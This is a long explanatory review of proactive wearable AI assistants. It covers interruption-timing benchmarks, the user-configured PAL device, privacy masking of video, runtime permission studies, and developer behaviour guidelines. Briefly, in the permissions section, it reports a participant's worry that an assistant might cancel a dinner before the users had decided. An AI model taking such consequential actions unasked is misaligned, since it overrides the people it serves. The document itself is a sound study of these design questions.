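Kundu and colleagues used the geometric mean to score models that had no special training for the task. On EgoProactive, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.57, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.46, and GPT-5.2 scored zero because it interrupted almost constantly. The better version of their own system, which they trained on four other video collections, scored 0.68.

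Giving the untrained models a written plan of the task made them interrupt too rarely. Claude interrupted at 72% of the scripted deviations without a plan and at 28% with one. Kundu and colleagues suspect that repeatedly naming the current step in the plan makes the model more likely to treat that step as still in progress. Training can correct this. One version of their system scored 0.57 with a plan it had written itself and 0.91 with the correct plan, so losing track of the task probably caused much of its error.

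The makers of all three models have since released stronger ones, so these scores don't show the limit of what models can do. Later tests with somewhat newer models still found serious problems. For the Microsoft study *Great! The Next Step Is*, Andrist, Bohus, Horvitz and colleagues (2026) asked models once a second whether a person wearing a headset had finished the current step. With video, Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 82.6% of these questions correctly. But an assistant that moved on at the first "yes" would have moved on at the wrong moment in 47.9% of the steps.

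The two figures are compatible because each step involved about 27 questions, and one wrong "yes" spoils the whole step. If a model wrongly answered "yes" to only 2% of questions, and its errors were independent, 42% of steps of that length would contain at least one wrong "yes".

Asking the model less often helped a great deal. In another version, Gemini estimated how many seconds the step would take and checked again only when that time was up. Premature or otherwise mistimed moves fell to 11.0% of steps, and the assistant still saved 31.9% of the time it could have saved. GPT-5.4, asked every second with a still image, saved about as much time but mistimed its moves in 20.4% of steps. A rule that ignored the camera and waited ten seconds longer than an expert had needed led to mistimed moves in 18.7% of steps, though it saved less time.

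Simple timers also do surprisingly well on another test. *Speak When You See It* (Chen, 2026) examined Ego-MC-Bench, a coaching test in which models must confirm finished steps and point out mistakes. A rule that raised an alarm 25 seconds into every step, without using the video, got an F1 of 0.373 for mistakes. The best published result was 0.27, and Qwen3.8-Max, a large model from 2026, reached 0.324. The timer would be useless as a coach because it confirmed no steps in time, but its score shows how much a model can gain from the timing of a task alone.

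Chen therefore trained a small model on pairs of moments from the same recording. Both moments came equally long after a step began, but the step was finished in only one, so the model could not learn to tell them apart by elapsed time. It ranked the finished step higher in 90% to 92% of new pairs. Umapathi compared the EgoProactive entry with always interrupting and never interrupting, but not with interrupting on a timer. Because a prompt was due in roughly every other segment, a model with a record of its last few decisions might earn part of its score by prompting at regular intervals.

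### Speaking aloud, and helping without a request

Testing only one decision every eight seconds also hides how late a prompt comes. *EgoVoice* (Kim, 2026) compared models' spoken help with what human instructors had said in 170 HoloAssist sessions. A prompt counted only if it began between 2.5 seconds before the instructor's remark and 1.5 seconds after it. Gemini Live and OpenAI's gpt-realtime-2, both built for live conversation, scored at most 0.03 for timing. Both wait for the user to speak, which people usually don't do when their hands are busy.

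Kim trained an open model on the instructors' timing and raised its F1 from 0.11 to 0.32, but it still missed more than 70% of the moments when the instructor spoke. When the trained model's advice matched an instruction that led to an action, the model was still talking as the person began that action in 28% of cases, compared with 62% for a text assistant connected to a synthetic voice. People who watched clips with both soundtracks preferred the trained model to the untrained one by 45% to 33%, with the rest undecided. The people in the recordings could not react to the new advice, so these results don't show whether it would have helped them.

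In the everyday part of *ProactEgoMem* (Liao, Kokowski and colleagues, 2026), a model watches 16 hours of clips in which nobody has asked for help. Every second, it decides whether to mention something worth noticing or remembering, such as a faucet left running, the text on a label or where someone put a hammer. The clips contain 1,242 such events, so the model should speak at about 2% of the decision points.

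The best F1 score any model achieved for notifications was 0.19, for tracking things that someone had switched on or opened. About one in seven of that model's notifications was right, and it missed nearly three-quarters of the events. The highest recall was 79.5%, for spotting useful text, but only 1.9% of that model's notifications were right. Models were worse at choosing when to act than at describing events. In a harder version, where they also had to record or track things in the background, they correctly described the events they detected in 87.8% of cases on average.

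Some help depends on events from hours or days earlier. *Vinci2* (Gong, Yan and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test called EgoServe, with about 3,400 occasions for help in 128 hours of video. They range from safety alerts to suggestions about habits that show up over several days. A model has to offer the right kind of help at roughly the right time. GPT-5-mini scored 4.7 out of 100. An assistant that added a searchable memory of earlier events to the same model scored 8.0. It did best at suggesting the next step of a task (24.7) and poorly at recalling earlier information (3.8). Gemini proposed the occasions and people checked them, so the labels record when help seemed appropriate to others, and the wearers might have disagreed.

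Personal information could narrow that gap. ContextAgent (2025) combines personal data with sensor data from smart glasses and earphones, though Gong and colleagues note that such systems have mostly worked from short stretches of sensor data. *EgoPro-Bench* (2026) pairs 2,400 videos with user profiles, so the right decision can depend on the person as well as the scene. However, the profiles are constructed, and a real person's tolerance for interruptions may differ from the profile.

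These tests divide time differently, so their base rates are hard to compare directly. A coach who speaks every 15 seconds has a base rate of 54% if the software decides every eight seconds, but only about 3% if it decides twice a second. Occasions per hour are a fairer comparison:

| Test | Occasions for help per hour | Has the user asked for guidance? | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| EgoProactive | 244 | Yes | 0.72 |
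| EgoVoice | 160 | Yes | 0.32 |
| ProactEgoMem | 78 | No | 0.19 |
| EgoServe | 27 | No | 0.08 |

Scores fall as occasions to speak become rarer. Part of the drop comes from the scoring, since only EgoProactive gives credit for correct silences and the other tests have stricter rules about timing or content. But rarity would lower precision even if the models and the rules stayed the same.

### From a coached task to an ordinary day

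Umapathi does not give the winning entry's recall on the hidden test. If help was due there as often as in the released videos, a recall of 72% and a false-alarm rate of 28% would produce a macro-F1 of 0.72. These are estimates, but they show what happens when the same detector faces other base rates:

| Decision points where help is due | Useful prompts per 1,000 decisions | False alarms per 1,000 decisions | Precision |
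|---|---|---|---|
| 54.3%, as in the contest | 391 | 128 | 75% |
| 11%, as with the looser labelling instructions | 79 | 249 | 24% |
| 1%, for an ordinary day | 7 | 277 | 2.5% |

A sixteen-hour day has 7,200 eight-second segments. If the wearer needed help in 1% of them, the assistant would give about 52 useful prompts and 2,000 false alarms, or one interruption every 28 seconds. By Horvitz's rule, that is acceptable only if one useful prompt outweighs 39 false alarms. The true share is probably lower than 1%, since few people need help 72 times a day.

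The false-alarm rate might be lower outside a coached task, because a model might not mistake someone reading on a sofa for a person between two steps of a recipe. It might also be higher, because the model was trained on people carrying out procedures. The low precision in ProactEgoMem suggests that false alarms are a real problem, although those models weren't trained for that test.

For half of its prompts to be useful at a 1% base rate, the winning entry would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.7% at the same recall. Accepting lower recall is more realistic. The free-writing model that Umapathi abandoned scored worse than a coin flip in the contest, but it might work better than the winning entry in a wearable assistant. It had no false alarms in 889 chances, so its true false-alarm rate is probably below about 0.34%. If that held all day, it would give about 10 useful prompts and at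 most 24 false alarms.

### What a coaching user could adjust

The yes-or-no design could let wearers adjust the threshold with a slider like Lumière's. The model's probabilities, like LookOut's, would first need correcting for the base rate, because help was due in about half of the model's training examples. If the probabilities are accurate at the contest's base rate, a score of 0.9 means about a 7% chance that help is due when the base rate is 1%. For a 40% chance, the score would have to be about 0.987. On a slider that ran from 0 to 1, nearly all the useful settings would be in the last few percent.

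Wearers could avoid much of this problem by switching coaching on for a particular job and off afterwards. This restores a high base rate, and the camera doesn't have to run for the rest of the day. The software would also need to recognise when the job is over, in case the wearer forgets to switch coaching off.

People doing the same job will want different amounts of help. Someone making halloumi for the first time may want to hear every step, while an experienced maker may want to hear only about mistakes. EgoProactive's official score counts prompts about steps and prompts about mistakes alike as interruptions, so a developer can't tell from a high score whether a "mistakes only" setting would work.

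## PAL: a wearable whose user chooses sensors, detectors and prompts

The MIT Media Lab developed PAL (Personalized Active Learner) from 2019 to 2021. Models in the EgoProactive contest had to determine when a wearer needed help, but PAL leaves most of that work to the wearer, who chooses which sensors run, teaches the device to recognize particular situations, and picks the message it plays in each one.

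*PAL* (Khan, Fernandes and colleagues, 2019) describes the first version. An ear hook holds a camera, a pulse sensor that touches the earlobe and a small speaker that leaves the ear open. A wire with a microphone connects the hook to a clip-on box, which contains a small computer, a chip for running neural networks and a battery. The wearer's phone supplies location and physical activity. A phone app has switches for individual sensors and detection models. The MIT Media Lab's project page, also titled *PAL*, lists "Enable, not enforce" as the project's first principle.

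### From ten pictures to a prompt

Suppose the wearer wants to start flossing. PAL's designers recommend attaching a new habit to an existing routine, so the wearer picks brushing their teeth. Khan and Maes (2021), in a later paper also titled *PAL*, explain how users train detectors, and Khan, Fernandes and Maes (2021), in a third *PAL* paper, explain the rules. The setup would go roughly like this:

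1. **Sensors.** The wearer turns on the camera in the app. The microphone and pulse sensor can stay off.
2. **Detector.** The wearer presses a button on the device, brushes their teeth while it takes about ten pictures, and presses the button again. In the app, they label the pictures "brushing teeth".
3. **Rule.** The wearer sets up a rule of the form "if this context, then this message", here "if brushing teeth, then play 'Now floss'".
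4. **Prompt.** The next evening, the camera takes a picture, the detector recognizes the scene in about three seconds, and the speaker plays the message.
5. **Correction.** If the detector makes a mistake, the wearer can relabel the picture.

Ten pictures are enough because the detector builds on a network that already distinguishes a thousand kinds of image. The network converts each picture into a list of numbers. The software then uses a method called weight imprinting, which averages the lists from each context's training pictures to make a template, and matches each new picture to the most similar template. Adding a context adds a template without changing the others, so removing one should be just as simple. Recognizing a face takes only one or two training pictures. For places such as rooms, the software groups similar pictures by itself, and the user only names the groups.

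A detector trained on ten pictures from one bathroom may learn more about the bathroom than about brushing teeth, so shaving at the same sink could trigger the flossing message. The wearer could fix this by training "shaving" as a separate context.

PAL's wearer judges when an interruption is worthwhile while writing the rule, and can revoke that judgement by deleting the rule. The rule includes no estimate of availability and no threshold for benefit against disruption. This makes the device predictable. If it plays an unwanted message, either the rule was a bad idea or the detector was wrong, and the wearer can tell which. ProMemAssist's users could not trace a badly timed remark in this way.

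The wearer also has to consider how often the camera takes a picture. In the 2019 field test, it took one every 15 minutes and whenever the wearer's location or activity changed. The scheduled pictures would miss a two-minute brushing session about seven times in eight. A picture every two minutes would catch nearly every session but would mean 480 pictures in a sixteen-hour day instead of 64, and the battery lasts only about five hours.

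The picture rate is therefore a privacy setting as well as a technical one. In the 2019 heart-rate application, the camera switched from a picture every 15 minutes to one every 3 minutes when heart-rate variability left the range the user had chosen. This helps users find out what stresses them, but it also means the device takes more pictures during an argument, when the other person is least likely to want to be photographed. Users could also change the picture frequency.

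### Four people, two days each

Khan and Maes tested the detectors with four people who wore PAL for two days each and collected about 1,000 pictures:

| Detector | Tested on | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Common objects | about 1,000 instances | 98.8% |
| Any face | about 180 instances | 88.8% |
| Faces the user had trained | 4 faces, 120 instances | 86.9% |
| Activities the user had trained | 7 activities, about 350 pictures | 87.2% |
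| Places grouped by the software | 19 places, about 300 pictures | 82% |

The object detector has the highest accuracy, but that figure is inflated because most kinds of object are absent from most pictures. Its F1 score is only 0.79, lower than the face detector's 0.90. The results for trained activities are respectable for ten pictures per activity. However, they cover only seven activities and four people, so they can't show how often the flossing message would play during the many hours when nobody is brushing their teeth.

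Each detector took about three seconds to run, and all five took about fifteen. That is fast enough for a flossing reminder but would be slow for a warning that someone is reaching for a hot pan.

The evidence for the pulse sensor is weaker. Khan and colleagues compared its heart-rate variability readings with an Apple Watch's in five people, using ten 30-second recordings from each, and found a correlation of 91%. The correlation with a chest-worn electrocardiogram was 75%. According to the 2019 paper, the 75% comes from one person sitting still for five half-hour recordings, two of which correlated above 90% and three between 60% and 70%. The 2021 paper repeats the 75% but describes the recordings as coming from each participant. Correlation is also the wrong measure for a rule that triggers below a fixed value, because a sensor that always read 20% too high would correlate perfectly with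 the electrocardiogram but still trigger at the wrong times.

Ten people rated how understandable PAL's speaker was on a scale from 1 to 5. The average was 4.2 in a quiet room, 2.9 with 60 decibels of background noise and 2.2 with 75. An electric toothbrush can be loud enough to make the speaker hard to understand, so the flossing message might work better as a chime.

### Did the prompts build habits?

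Khan and Maes report that prompts in visual contexts can double habit formation compared with existing methods. The claim seems to be based on a four-week pilot with ten people. One group got prompts when the camera recognized a specific situation, and the other got them based on time, location and physical activity. Participants filled in questionnaires about how habitual and automatic the new behavior had become.

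Khan's doctoral thesis, *Investigating Interventions in Fine-grained Contexts for Habit Formation* (2024), reports the results more cautiously. Average scores on both measures rose by a larger percentage in the camera group. The median habit score also rose more in that group, but the median automaticity score rose about equally in both. In a study this small, one person can shift the average a lot. If each group had five people, one person whose score doubled would add 20 percentage points to the group's average gain and might not move the median. MIT Media Lab's *Mina Khan Dissertation Defense* (2024) reports that the differences are not statistically significant, so "double" is not a usable estimate.

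The habits persisted in both groups one week and ten weeks after the prompts stopped. This is encouraging for a device meant to become unnecessary, but both groups had received prompts, so some of the lasting change may have come from the participants' own determination.

Khan also tested specific triggers on computers. Thirty-one people used a browser extension that prompted them when they opened particular websites, at regular intervals, or at random times. After six weeks, the website group had gained most on both average and median scores. Two weeks after the prompts ended, it still had the largest average gain, but the group with regular intervals had the largest median gain. Better evidence for PAL's approach is that participants in the two studies said prompts tied to specific situations came at more suitable moments and disrupted them less.

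### What users can't set up in advance

Writing their own rules is demanding for users. In *DIY Digital Interventions* (2024), 28 people planned a change in their own behavior at a two-day workshop, turned the plan into automations on a mobile device, and used them for up to three weeks. Some struggled to find a signal of the behavior that their device could detect. A phone can easily detect that someone has arrived home, but not that they are about to snap at their children. Even failed attempts helped by making people more aware of their behavior.

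Better training methods reduce the effort and can sometimes make the camera unnecessary. *WatchGuardian* (Lei, Cao et al., 2025) lets people teach a smartwatch to recognize habits such as nail-biting from its motion sensor. In tests with 26 people, accuracy was 76.8% with three examples, 84.7% with five and 87.7% with ten. In a four-hour study with 21 people, the watch reduced the unwanted action by 64% and outperformed a rule-based method by 29%. Four hours is too short to detect a decline like the one found over several weeks in HeartSteps. But a motion sensor on the wrist doesn't record anyone else in the room, and it could probably recognize toothbrushing too.

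User-trained detectors suit frequent, harmless routines, but better training does not help with events that people can't or shouldn't rehearse. A user can't safely set fire to a pan ten times to train a detector, and few people would think of training one until after the first fire. For rare emergencies, the maker has to supply the detector, and the wearer controls it by turning it on or off, as with Fall Detection on the Apple Watch.

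The MIT Media Lab planned to use reinforcement learning to suggest better prompts. That might have reduced the user's work, as the HeartSteps algorithm did, but users would also have found it harder to know why PAL was speaking.

### What stays on the device

Running the detectors on the device protects the wearer because a company can't leak, sell or hand over pictures it never receives. The 2021 version of PAL both trained and ran its detectors on the wearable. But the 2019 version had an optional cloud database, and turning on its language-learning application sent pictures to a server, because the software that wrote scene descriptions could not run on the wearable's chip.

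On-device processing doesn't limit what the software infers. PAL could work out that the wearer was with a particular colleague, in a particular bar, with unusual heart-rate variability. Those few words are much easier to search than hours of pictures, and may be more useful to someone who gets hold of the device or the account. PAL's web app could display both the models' results and the raw sensor data.

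It also does little for bystanders. Without another person's knowledge, a wearer can train a face detector from a single picture of them and record their name, which PAL will then say in the wearer's ear the next time they meet. Khan and Maes mention that on-device software could hide bystanders' faces, but they deliberately made the camera inconspicuous, which makes it harder for bystanders to notice and object.

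Zhang and colleagues point out that a wearer's consent does not authorize recording other people or drawing inferences about them. Gao and colleagues cite a survey in which bystanders had different wishes about being recorded, being identified and having things inferred about them. Keeping pictures on the device may satisfy a bystander who objects to a company having them, but it won't satisfy one who objects to being identified.

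### One model in place of many detectors

Because PAL uses separate detectors, turning one off has a fairly clear effect. If the wearer deletes the template for brushing teeth, no other template can report that activity. The control is still incomplete, because the general object detector recognizes 90 kinds of object, including toothbrushes and wine glasses. If the wearer deleted a "drinking" detector, the device could still detect a wine glass.

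A general vision-language model, which can describe almost any picture in words, makes the problem much worse. Maes also worked on Mirai, the assistant that nudges wearers in a clone of their own voice. Mirai sends batches of camera frames to GPT-4o with instructions to describe the place, the objects, what is happening and what the wearer is doing (Fang, Samaradivakara and colleagues, *Mirai*, 2025). A second model then checks whether the description is relevant to the wearer's goal.

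This removes most of the setup. Someone who wants to eat better only has to say so, and Mirai can advise against a doughnut that nobody trained it to recognize. But Mirai has no doughnut detector to switch off. A wearer who wants comments on snacks but not on alcohol can reword the goal. That may stop Mirai from commenting on wine, but it only changes the intervention. GPT-4o will still receive the picture and may still describe the bottle.

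The developer could try to remove the ability itself through what researchers call unlearning, but this is hard to do selectively. In *SIEVE*, Goh, Cap and colleagues (2026) try to make models forget private facts about a person while keeping permitted ones, and explain that both can depend on the same pictures and internal representations. *What Does It Mean to Forget a Person?* (2026) likewise reports that a model's knowledge of someone is spread across its handling of language and images, so suppressing one part leaves traces.

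Unlearning can also look more successful than it is. In *On the Robustness of Machine Unlearning for Vision-Language Models* (2026), several methods seemed to work when judged by the model's generated answers, but did not consistently suppress its ability to recognize the person. The method in *Object Hallucination-Free Reinforcement Unlearning for Vision-Language Models* (2026) requires people to compile target words, synonyms and prompts for each new case, which is work for a developer rather than a setting a wearer could change. Millions of people may also share the same model, so one person's choice would require a separate version or add-on.

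### Hiding things before the model sees them

The more promising approach is to leave the general model unchanged and control what reaches it. *EgoVeil* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) divides each video frame into regions and decides whether to keep each one, mask it or ask the wearer. A locally run vision-language model first describes every region without knowing the wearer's preferences. A second model then compares the description with the wearer's earlier decisions. The system stores each of the wearer's answers in an explicit memory, so it can adapt without retraining.

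Ten people recorded about six hours of their daily lives with Ray-Ban Meta glasses and marked what they would want hidden. They disagreed about the same things; for example, three considered the shipping labels on packages private, while two were happy to share unopened packages. They couldn't list all their preferences in advance and refined them as new situations came up, which is a problem for any settings page and for PAL's rules.

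EgoVeil needed its memory of earlier decisions to do much better than guessing. Balanced accuracy gives equal weight to the regions people wanted hidden and those they didn't, so guessing would score about 50%. EgoVeil scored 56.6% without the memory and 95.8% with the full history. In the main test, in which every user started with an empty memory, its balanced accuracy was 91.9%, and it masked 84.4% of the regions that people wanted hidden.

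At 84% recall per region, roughly one private region in six stays visible, and one visible frame may be enough to read an address. If a label appeared in five frames and the errors were independent, the chance of exposing it at least once would be 57%. Errors in neighboring frames tend to coincide, so the real figure is probably lower, but it is still higher than the chance of exposure in a single frame.

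A sensible version would mask uncertain regions immediately and ask the wearer about them in the evening, to avoid interrupting. It could also let the wearer select one detected object and apply that choice to a whole group of related items, as *VisGuardian* (2026) does.

EgoVeil lets the wearer control what the assistant receives. Its local model still makes inferences about private regions, because it has to describe them to hide them. The wearer, not the bystander, decides whose face to mask.

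*SAGE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) intervenes one step later. The glasses convert a picture into the numbers that a language model reads, alter those numbers to remove private attributes, and send only the altered version to a phone or server. Encryption alone would not hide these attributes from the receiving computer, which has to decrypt the data to use it. Changing the language model would not be enough either, because someone with access to the incoming data could analyze it with a different model.

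On real smart glasses, SAGE processed each picture in 9.7 seconds, down from 16.0 for an earlier high-resolution version, and kept about 86% of that version's success at answering useful questions. When Li and colleagues directly asked for a private attribute, about 11% of answers still contained it with either version. Ten seconds is acceptable for a question about a road sign but too slow for many warnings. The protective step is also fixed before use, so the user can't switch it on or off.

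PAL's small detectors could still be useful for controlling when a general model receives pictures. Smart glasses already use small detectors to decide when to wake a larger model, which saves battery power. If the wearer trained and controlled those detectors, they could let the larger model receive pictures only at the kitchen counter. "Off" would mean the model gets no pictures from the bedroom or the office. At the counter, it would still get everything in view, including the wine, the unopened post and anyone else cooking.

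## Permissions and guidelines for assistants that are always listening

When a phone app asks to use the microphone, the user can give it access to all of the audio or none. That works for a voice recorder, but an assistant that adds plans to a calendar needs only the few sentences in which somebody makes a plan, and nobody can list those in advance. Malkin, Egelman and Wagner (2019), in *Privacy Controls for Always-Listening Devices*, point out that a microphone permission doesn't limit what Siri or Alexa hears or how it uses the data.

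Ordinary permission systems base decisions on which app requests which sensor, and perhaps when. A couple could discuss dinner or a medical diagnosis at the same table at the same hour, and such a system would treat both conversations alike. A useful control has to take into account what people say, so some software must process all of their speech first. PAL's user-trained detectors reduce this problem, but only in situations the user thought of beforehand. Malkin and colleagues assume that users trust the assistant's maker with all the audio, and focus on restricting third-party apps.

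### Asking at the moment of use

In *Runtime Permissions for Privacy in Proactive Intelligent Assistants*, Malkin, Wagner and Egelman (2022) tested a permission that covers a few spoken words instead of a whole sensor. In their design, an app can hear everything but can't send any of it out without approval. If someone asks a companion "Is it warm in Hawaii?", the weather app picks out "Hawaii", and the user is asked to approve sending that one word to the app's server.

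No such assistant was on sale, so a researcher played the part. Twenty-three pairs of people, mostly couples and relatives, talked over a video call about cooking dinner, weekend plans and a vacation. The researcher listened and put ticket prices, weather forecasts and the like on a shared screen, usually 5 to 25 seconds after the relevant remark. Permission requests appeared on the same screen with the sound of a bell, and participants answered aloud. Each pair tried three versions:

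- **Ask every time.** Every attempt to use something the pair had said produced a request.
- **Rules.** The request also offered "always allow" and "always deny", which applied to one app and one kind of information, such as the weather app and locations.
- **Learning.** Each app asked once or twice, after which the assistant behaved as if it had learned the pair's preferences.

In each session, one app requested the last thing anyone had said, which it had no use for. This was a celebrity-gossip app, a bedtime-story app or a smart light bulb.

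Participants allowed most of the ordinary requests but fewer than a quarter of the inappropriate ones, or at most 17 of the 69 made (one per session). This is encouraging, but the inappropriate requests were easy to spot. A bedtime-story app stands out in a conversation about dinner, whereas a weather app that wanted locations to sell would have looked normal. Most people who noticed the odd requests weren't worried and assumed the assistant had misheard. An app that can keep asking also has more chances to get approval. If a distracted user approves one bad request in five, an app that asks seven times has a 79% chance of at least one approval.

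All participants, including those who cared most about privacy, agreed that the version that asked permission every time made too many requests, even though its session lasted only five minutes. That session always came first, so some of the irritation may have come from using an unfamiliar system. Still, Malkin and colleagues conclude that none of the three versions would be acceptable in a real product without changes.

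### When a permission request is worth the interruption

A permission request is an interruption, so a control meant to restrain an intrusive assistant can make it more intrusive. The assistant also has to ask before it knows whether it will find anything useful. Suppose it looks something up 60 times a day and finds 6 things worth mentioning. If it asks permission each time, it interrupts 66 times to deliver 6 useful suggestions. Its precision is then 9%, about the same as that of the imaginary kitchen detector in the first section, even though the assistant never makes a useless suggestion.

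Participants could glance at a screen, but an earpiece has to speak its permission requests. A request can also reveal a secret. Some participants worried that the assistant would give away plans for a surprise party, and a spoken request to share the word "Hawaii" could similarly spoil a surprise trip.

Horvitz's approach of pricing interruptions suggests when an assistant should ask permission. Let *r* be the probability that the wearer would refuse, D the damage if the assistant acts against the wearer's wishes, and *q* the cost of the question. Asking is worthwhile when *r* × D is greater than *q*, provided the wearer answers carefully. Suppose a question costs 10 cents' worth of attention and the chance of a refusal is 10%. An unwanted weather search might do 2 cents of damage, so the expected loss is 0.2 cents and the assistant shouldn't ask. It should ask before cancelling a dinner,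 because doing that wrongly might do $20 of damage, for an expected loss of $2.

This fits what participants said. They worried much more about the assistant buying things, messaging people or changing their plans than about what would happen to their data. One imagined discussing whether to cancel a dinner and having the assistant cancel it before they had decided.

But people can underestimate the damage from a leak, because it often comes later and from an unexpected source. One participant observed that even a dinner reservation for seven o'clock could be useful to a stalker. If D is large enough, the assistant would also be justified in asking the user before it runs a silent search.

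### What each alternative protects and costs

| Control | What it protects | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| **Ask once per app and kind of information** | Keeps each app to its own subject | The user may misunderstand or forget a permanent choice |
| **Ask at each use** | Lets the user stop particular words from leaving | One interruption per use, and growing inattention |
| **Learn the user's choices** | Applies earlier decisions to new cases | Mistakes that the user may never see |
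| **Filter by topic** | Keeps whole subjects from the assistant | Lost suggestions, and a filter that has to listen |
| **Hardware switch** | Stops all recording, whatever the software does | Every feature that needs the sensor, and people forget to use it |
| **Indicator light** | Tells the user and bystanders that the device is recording | Prevents nothing by itself |
| **Log for later review** | Helps the user find and correct mistakes | The information has already gone |

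Nearly half of the participants found the Rules version confusing, even though it asks only once. Some weren't sure whether "always allow" covered the app or only the words they had just spoken, and one assumed that the choice would reset the next day. Choosing among four answers also slowed people down, which one participant called "paralysis by analysis". People who distrusted automation still tended to prefer Rules because they made the decisions themselves.

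A slight majority preferred Learning. Its weakness is that people refused requests for two reasons. Occasionally they thought an app shouldn't have the information, but more often they didn't want the service at that moment, as when the assistant offered directions to a familiar place. Software that treated this refusal as a privacy preference might stop offering directions to unfamiliar places too. A second refusal button could separate "not now" from "don't use this", but it would bring back some of the complexity that people disliked in Rules.

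In 2022, the researchers doubted that software could learn such preferences well enough. EgoVeil's later success at masking video makes the idea more realistic, but its participants marked what they wanted hidden, so their answers were clearly about privacy. An assistant that learned from everyday refusals would have messier data, because a refusal may not be about privacy.

A topic filter works without asking the user anything during a conversation. A small program on the device could hold each sentence for a moment, check it for subjects such as bank details, and pass on only the sentences that don't mention them. Suppose the wearer hears or speaks 5,000 sentences a day, 50 of them sensitive, and the filter catches 95% of those while wrongly blocking 2% of the others. It would let 2 or 3 sensitive sentences through and block 99 harmless ones, so about two-thirds of the blocked sentences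 would be harmless. That ratio would be intolerable for spoken alerts, but a wrongly blocked sentence interrupts nobody and loses at most a suggestion, so the designer can set the filter to block sentences even when it is unsure.

The filter still needs sensible categories. One participant's list of banned words included "order" and "money", which would also block a conversation about ordering a pizza. Card numbers are fairly easy to recognize, but gossip, which participants also wanted to protect, is much harder. When asked about reading a credit card number aloud near the assistant, only one participant thought the permission system alone would be enough. The others described precautions such as leaving the room or unplugging the device.

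A switch that physically disconnects the microphone is the strongest protection, and participants considered an off switch very important. But *Alexa, Are You Listening?* (Lau, Zimmerman and Schaub, 2018) found that people rarely use smart speakers' privacy controls, which don't fit their needs well. Five participants in the 2022 study said they would forget to turn continuous listening off. Office workers had the same trouble with do-not-disturb.

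Indicator lights matter most to bystanders, who can't see the wearer's settings. A light that shows whether the microphone is on would stay lit all day on an always-listening device, so people would soon ignore it. A light that came on only when information left the device would be more informative. Malkin and colleagues note that small devices leave little room for such signals. They also point out that an immediate response alerts the user to an accidental activation. A discreet action, such as quietly adding an event to a calendar, can make such errors harder to notice.

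The researchers also described a fourth version, which would approve everything automatically and keep a log for the user to check later. Most participants preferred it to the three they had tried, but only a minority had opened the review screen during the sessions, mostly out of curiosity. The sessions were short, so people might look more often at home, especially after something suspicious. *Privacy Attitudes of Smart Speaker Users* (Malkin, Deatrick and colleagues, 2019) gives little reason to expect this. It surveyed 116 smart-speaker owners and found that many had mistaken beliefs about the recordings their devices saved. A log is also another private record to protect, including from other people in the house. More than half of the pairs in the 2022 study independently asked for voice identification, which could keep one person's history hidden from another.

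Malkin and colleagues recommend combining several of these controls. The assistant would listen continuously only during conversations or short periods the user had chosen. During these, it would approve searches automatically and keep a log. It would block sensitive topics by default and ask before doing anything with consequences beyond displaying information.

The paper justifies limiting listening to periods the user chooses by saying that most participants were uncomfortable with continuous listening, but elsewhere it reports that continuous listening did not bother people on the whole. A better justification is that someone who forgets to start a listening period loses a few suggestions, while someone who forgets to mute an always-on assistant may have a private conversation recorded. The drawback is that an emergency can happen outside the chosen periods. A detector that recognizes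 only smoke alarms could run all the time, much as smart speakers already listen for their wake word.

The study's participants had also agreed to talk in front of the assistant. A wearable assistant can hear people who may not have agreed, and a permission request that only the wearer can answer gives them no say.

### Microsoft's guidelines

In its 2019 guidelines for human-AI interaction, Microsoft advises designers to time interruptions according to the user's task and surroundings, and to make unwanted services easy to dismiss or ignore. It also advises them to let users "globally customize what the AI system monitors and how it behaves".

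The company's researchers tested all 18 guidelines by having 49 design practitioners look for examples of 20 popular AI products following or breaking them. This was a reasonable way to check whether designers could understand the guidelines and apply them to many kinds of product, but it did not test whether products that follow them interrupt people at better moments.

On a wearable, the guidelines on timing and customization can also conflict. The assistant needs sensor data to time its interruptions well, but customization lets the user turn the sensors off. For example, muting ProMemAssist's microphone removes information it uses to decide when to interrupt.

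### What OpenAI and Anthropic want their models to do

Many newer assistants rely on general-purpose language models, so how a developer trains a model to behave also affects when an assistant speaks up. OpenAI and Anthropic both publish descriptions of how they want their models to behave.

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, January 2026), Anthropic's guidelines for its model Claude, says that Claude should point out, but not necessarily fix, other bugs it finds while fixing the one a user asked about. If the user wants a repair done in a way Claude disagrees with, Claude can object but should respect the user's decision. An assistant in glasses that followed this guidance would mention that two appointments overlap and leave the wearer to move one.

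Askell and colleagues also want Claude to consider the user's long-term wellbeing without being paternalistic. If a user mentions that they will lose their job unless they fix some code, Claude might consider whether to address the user's stress. As in Affective Agent, deciding whether to comment is separate from detecting stress. Claude should also take into account the interests of people who aren't giving it instructions, which would include bystanders.

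Anthropic does not consider an unhelpful response automatically safe, which amounts to counting missed moments as well as false alarms. In a chat window, the user is already reading, so an extra remark does little harm. With LookOut's benefit of 0.6 and a harm of only 0.05, Horvitz's threshold is 0.08. It rises to 0.4 for a spoken interruption with a harm of 0.4. A model that learned from chats how readily to volunteer information could therefore talk far too much through an earpiece.

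OpenAI revised its Model Spec on October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't address. One of the revised spec's five values is human agency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarizes as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

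*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes passages that show how OpenAI wants to limit a model's initiative. A model may help a user reconsider an angry email, but it should not treat its prediction of what the user will eventually decide "as a decision the user has already made". When it finds an opportunity the user might want, it should check with them. Mowshowitz regrets that OpenAI now lets users explicitly override the principle that a model should control side effects.

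A new section deals with the use of memories and other context. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), a German guide to the changes, quotes the rule that a model should not use or mention context "merely because it is available". Several of the principles it describes would suit a wearable assistant well:

- **One request is not a standing preference.** If a wearer asks for a medicine reminder tonight, the assistant should not assume they want one every night.
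- **Instructions outrank guesses.** A preference that the model has inferred can't override an explicit instruction from the same or a higher level of authority. Evidence that a wearer likes reminders would not justify breaking their rule against reminders at dinner.
- **Unusual actions need a question.** An agent that pays bills automatically should ask first if the recipient's bank details have changed. This is the *r* × D rule again, because the change raises both the chance of a mistake and the possible damage.
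- **The audience matters.** If a user has told the model that she is pregnant, it should not reveal this in a draft to her colleagues. By the same reasoning, glasses should not announce her prenatal appointment through open speakers in a meeting.

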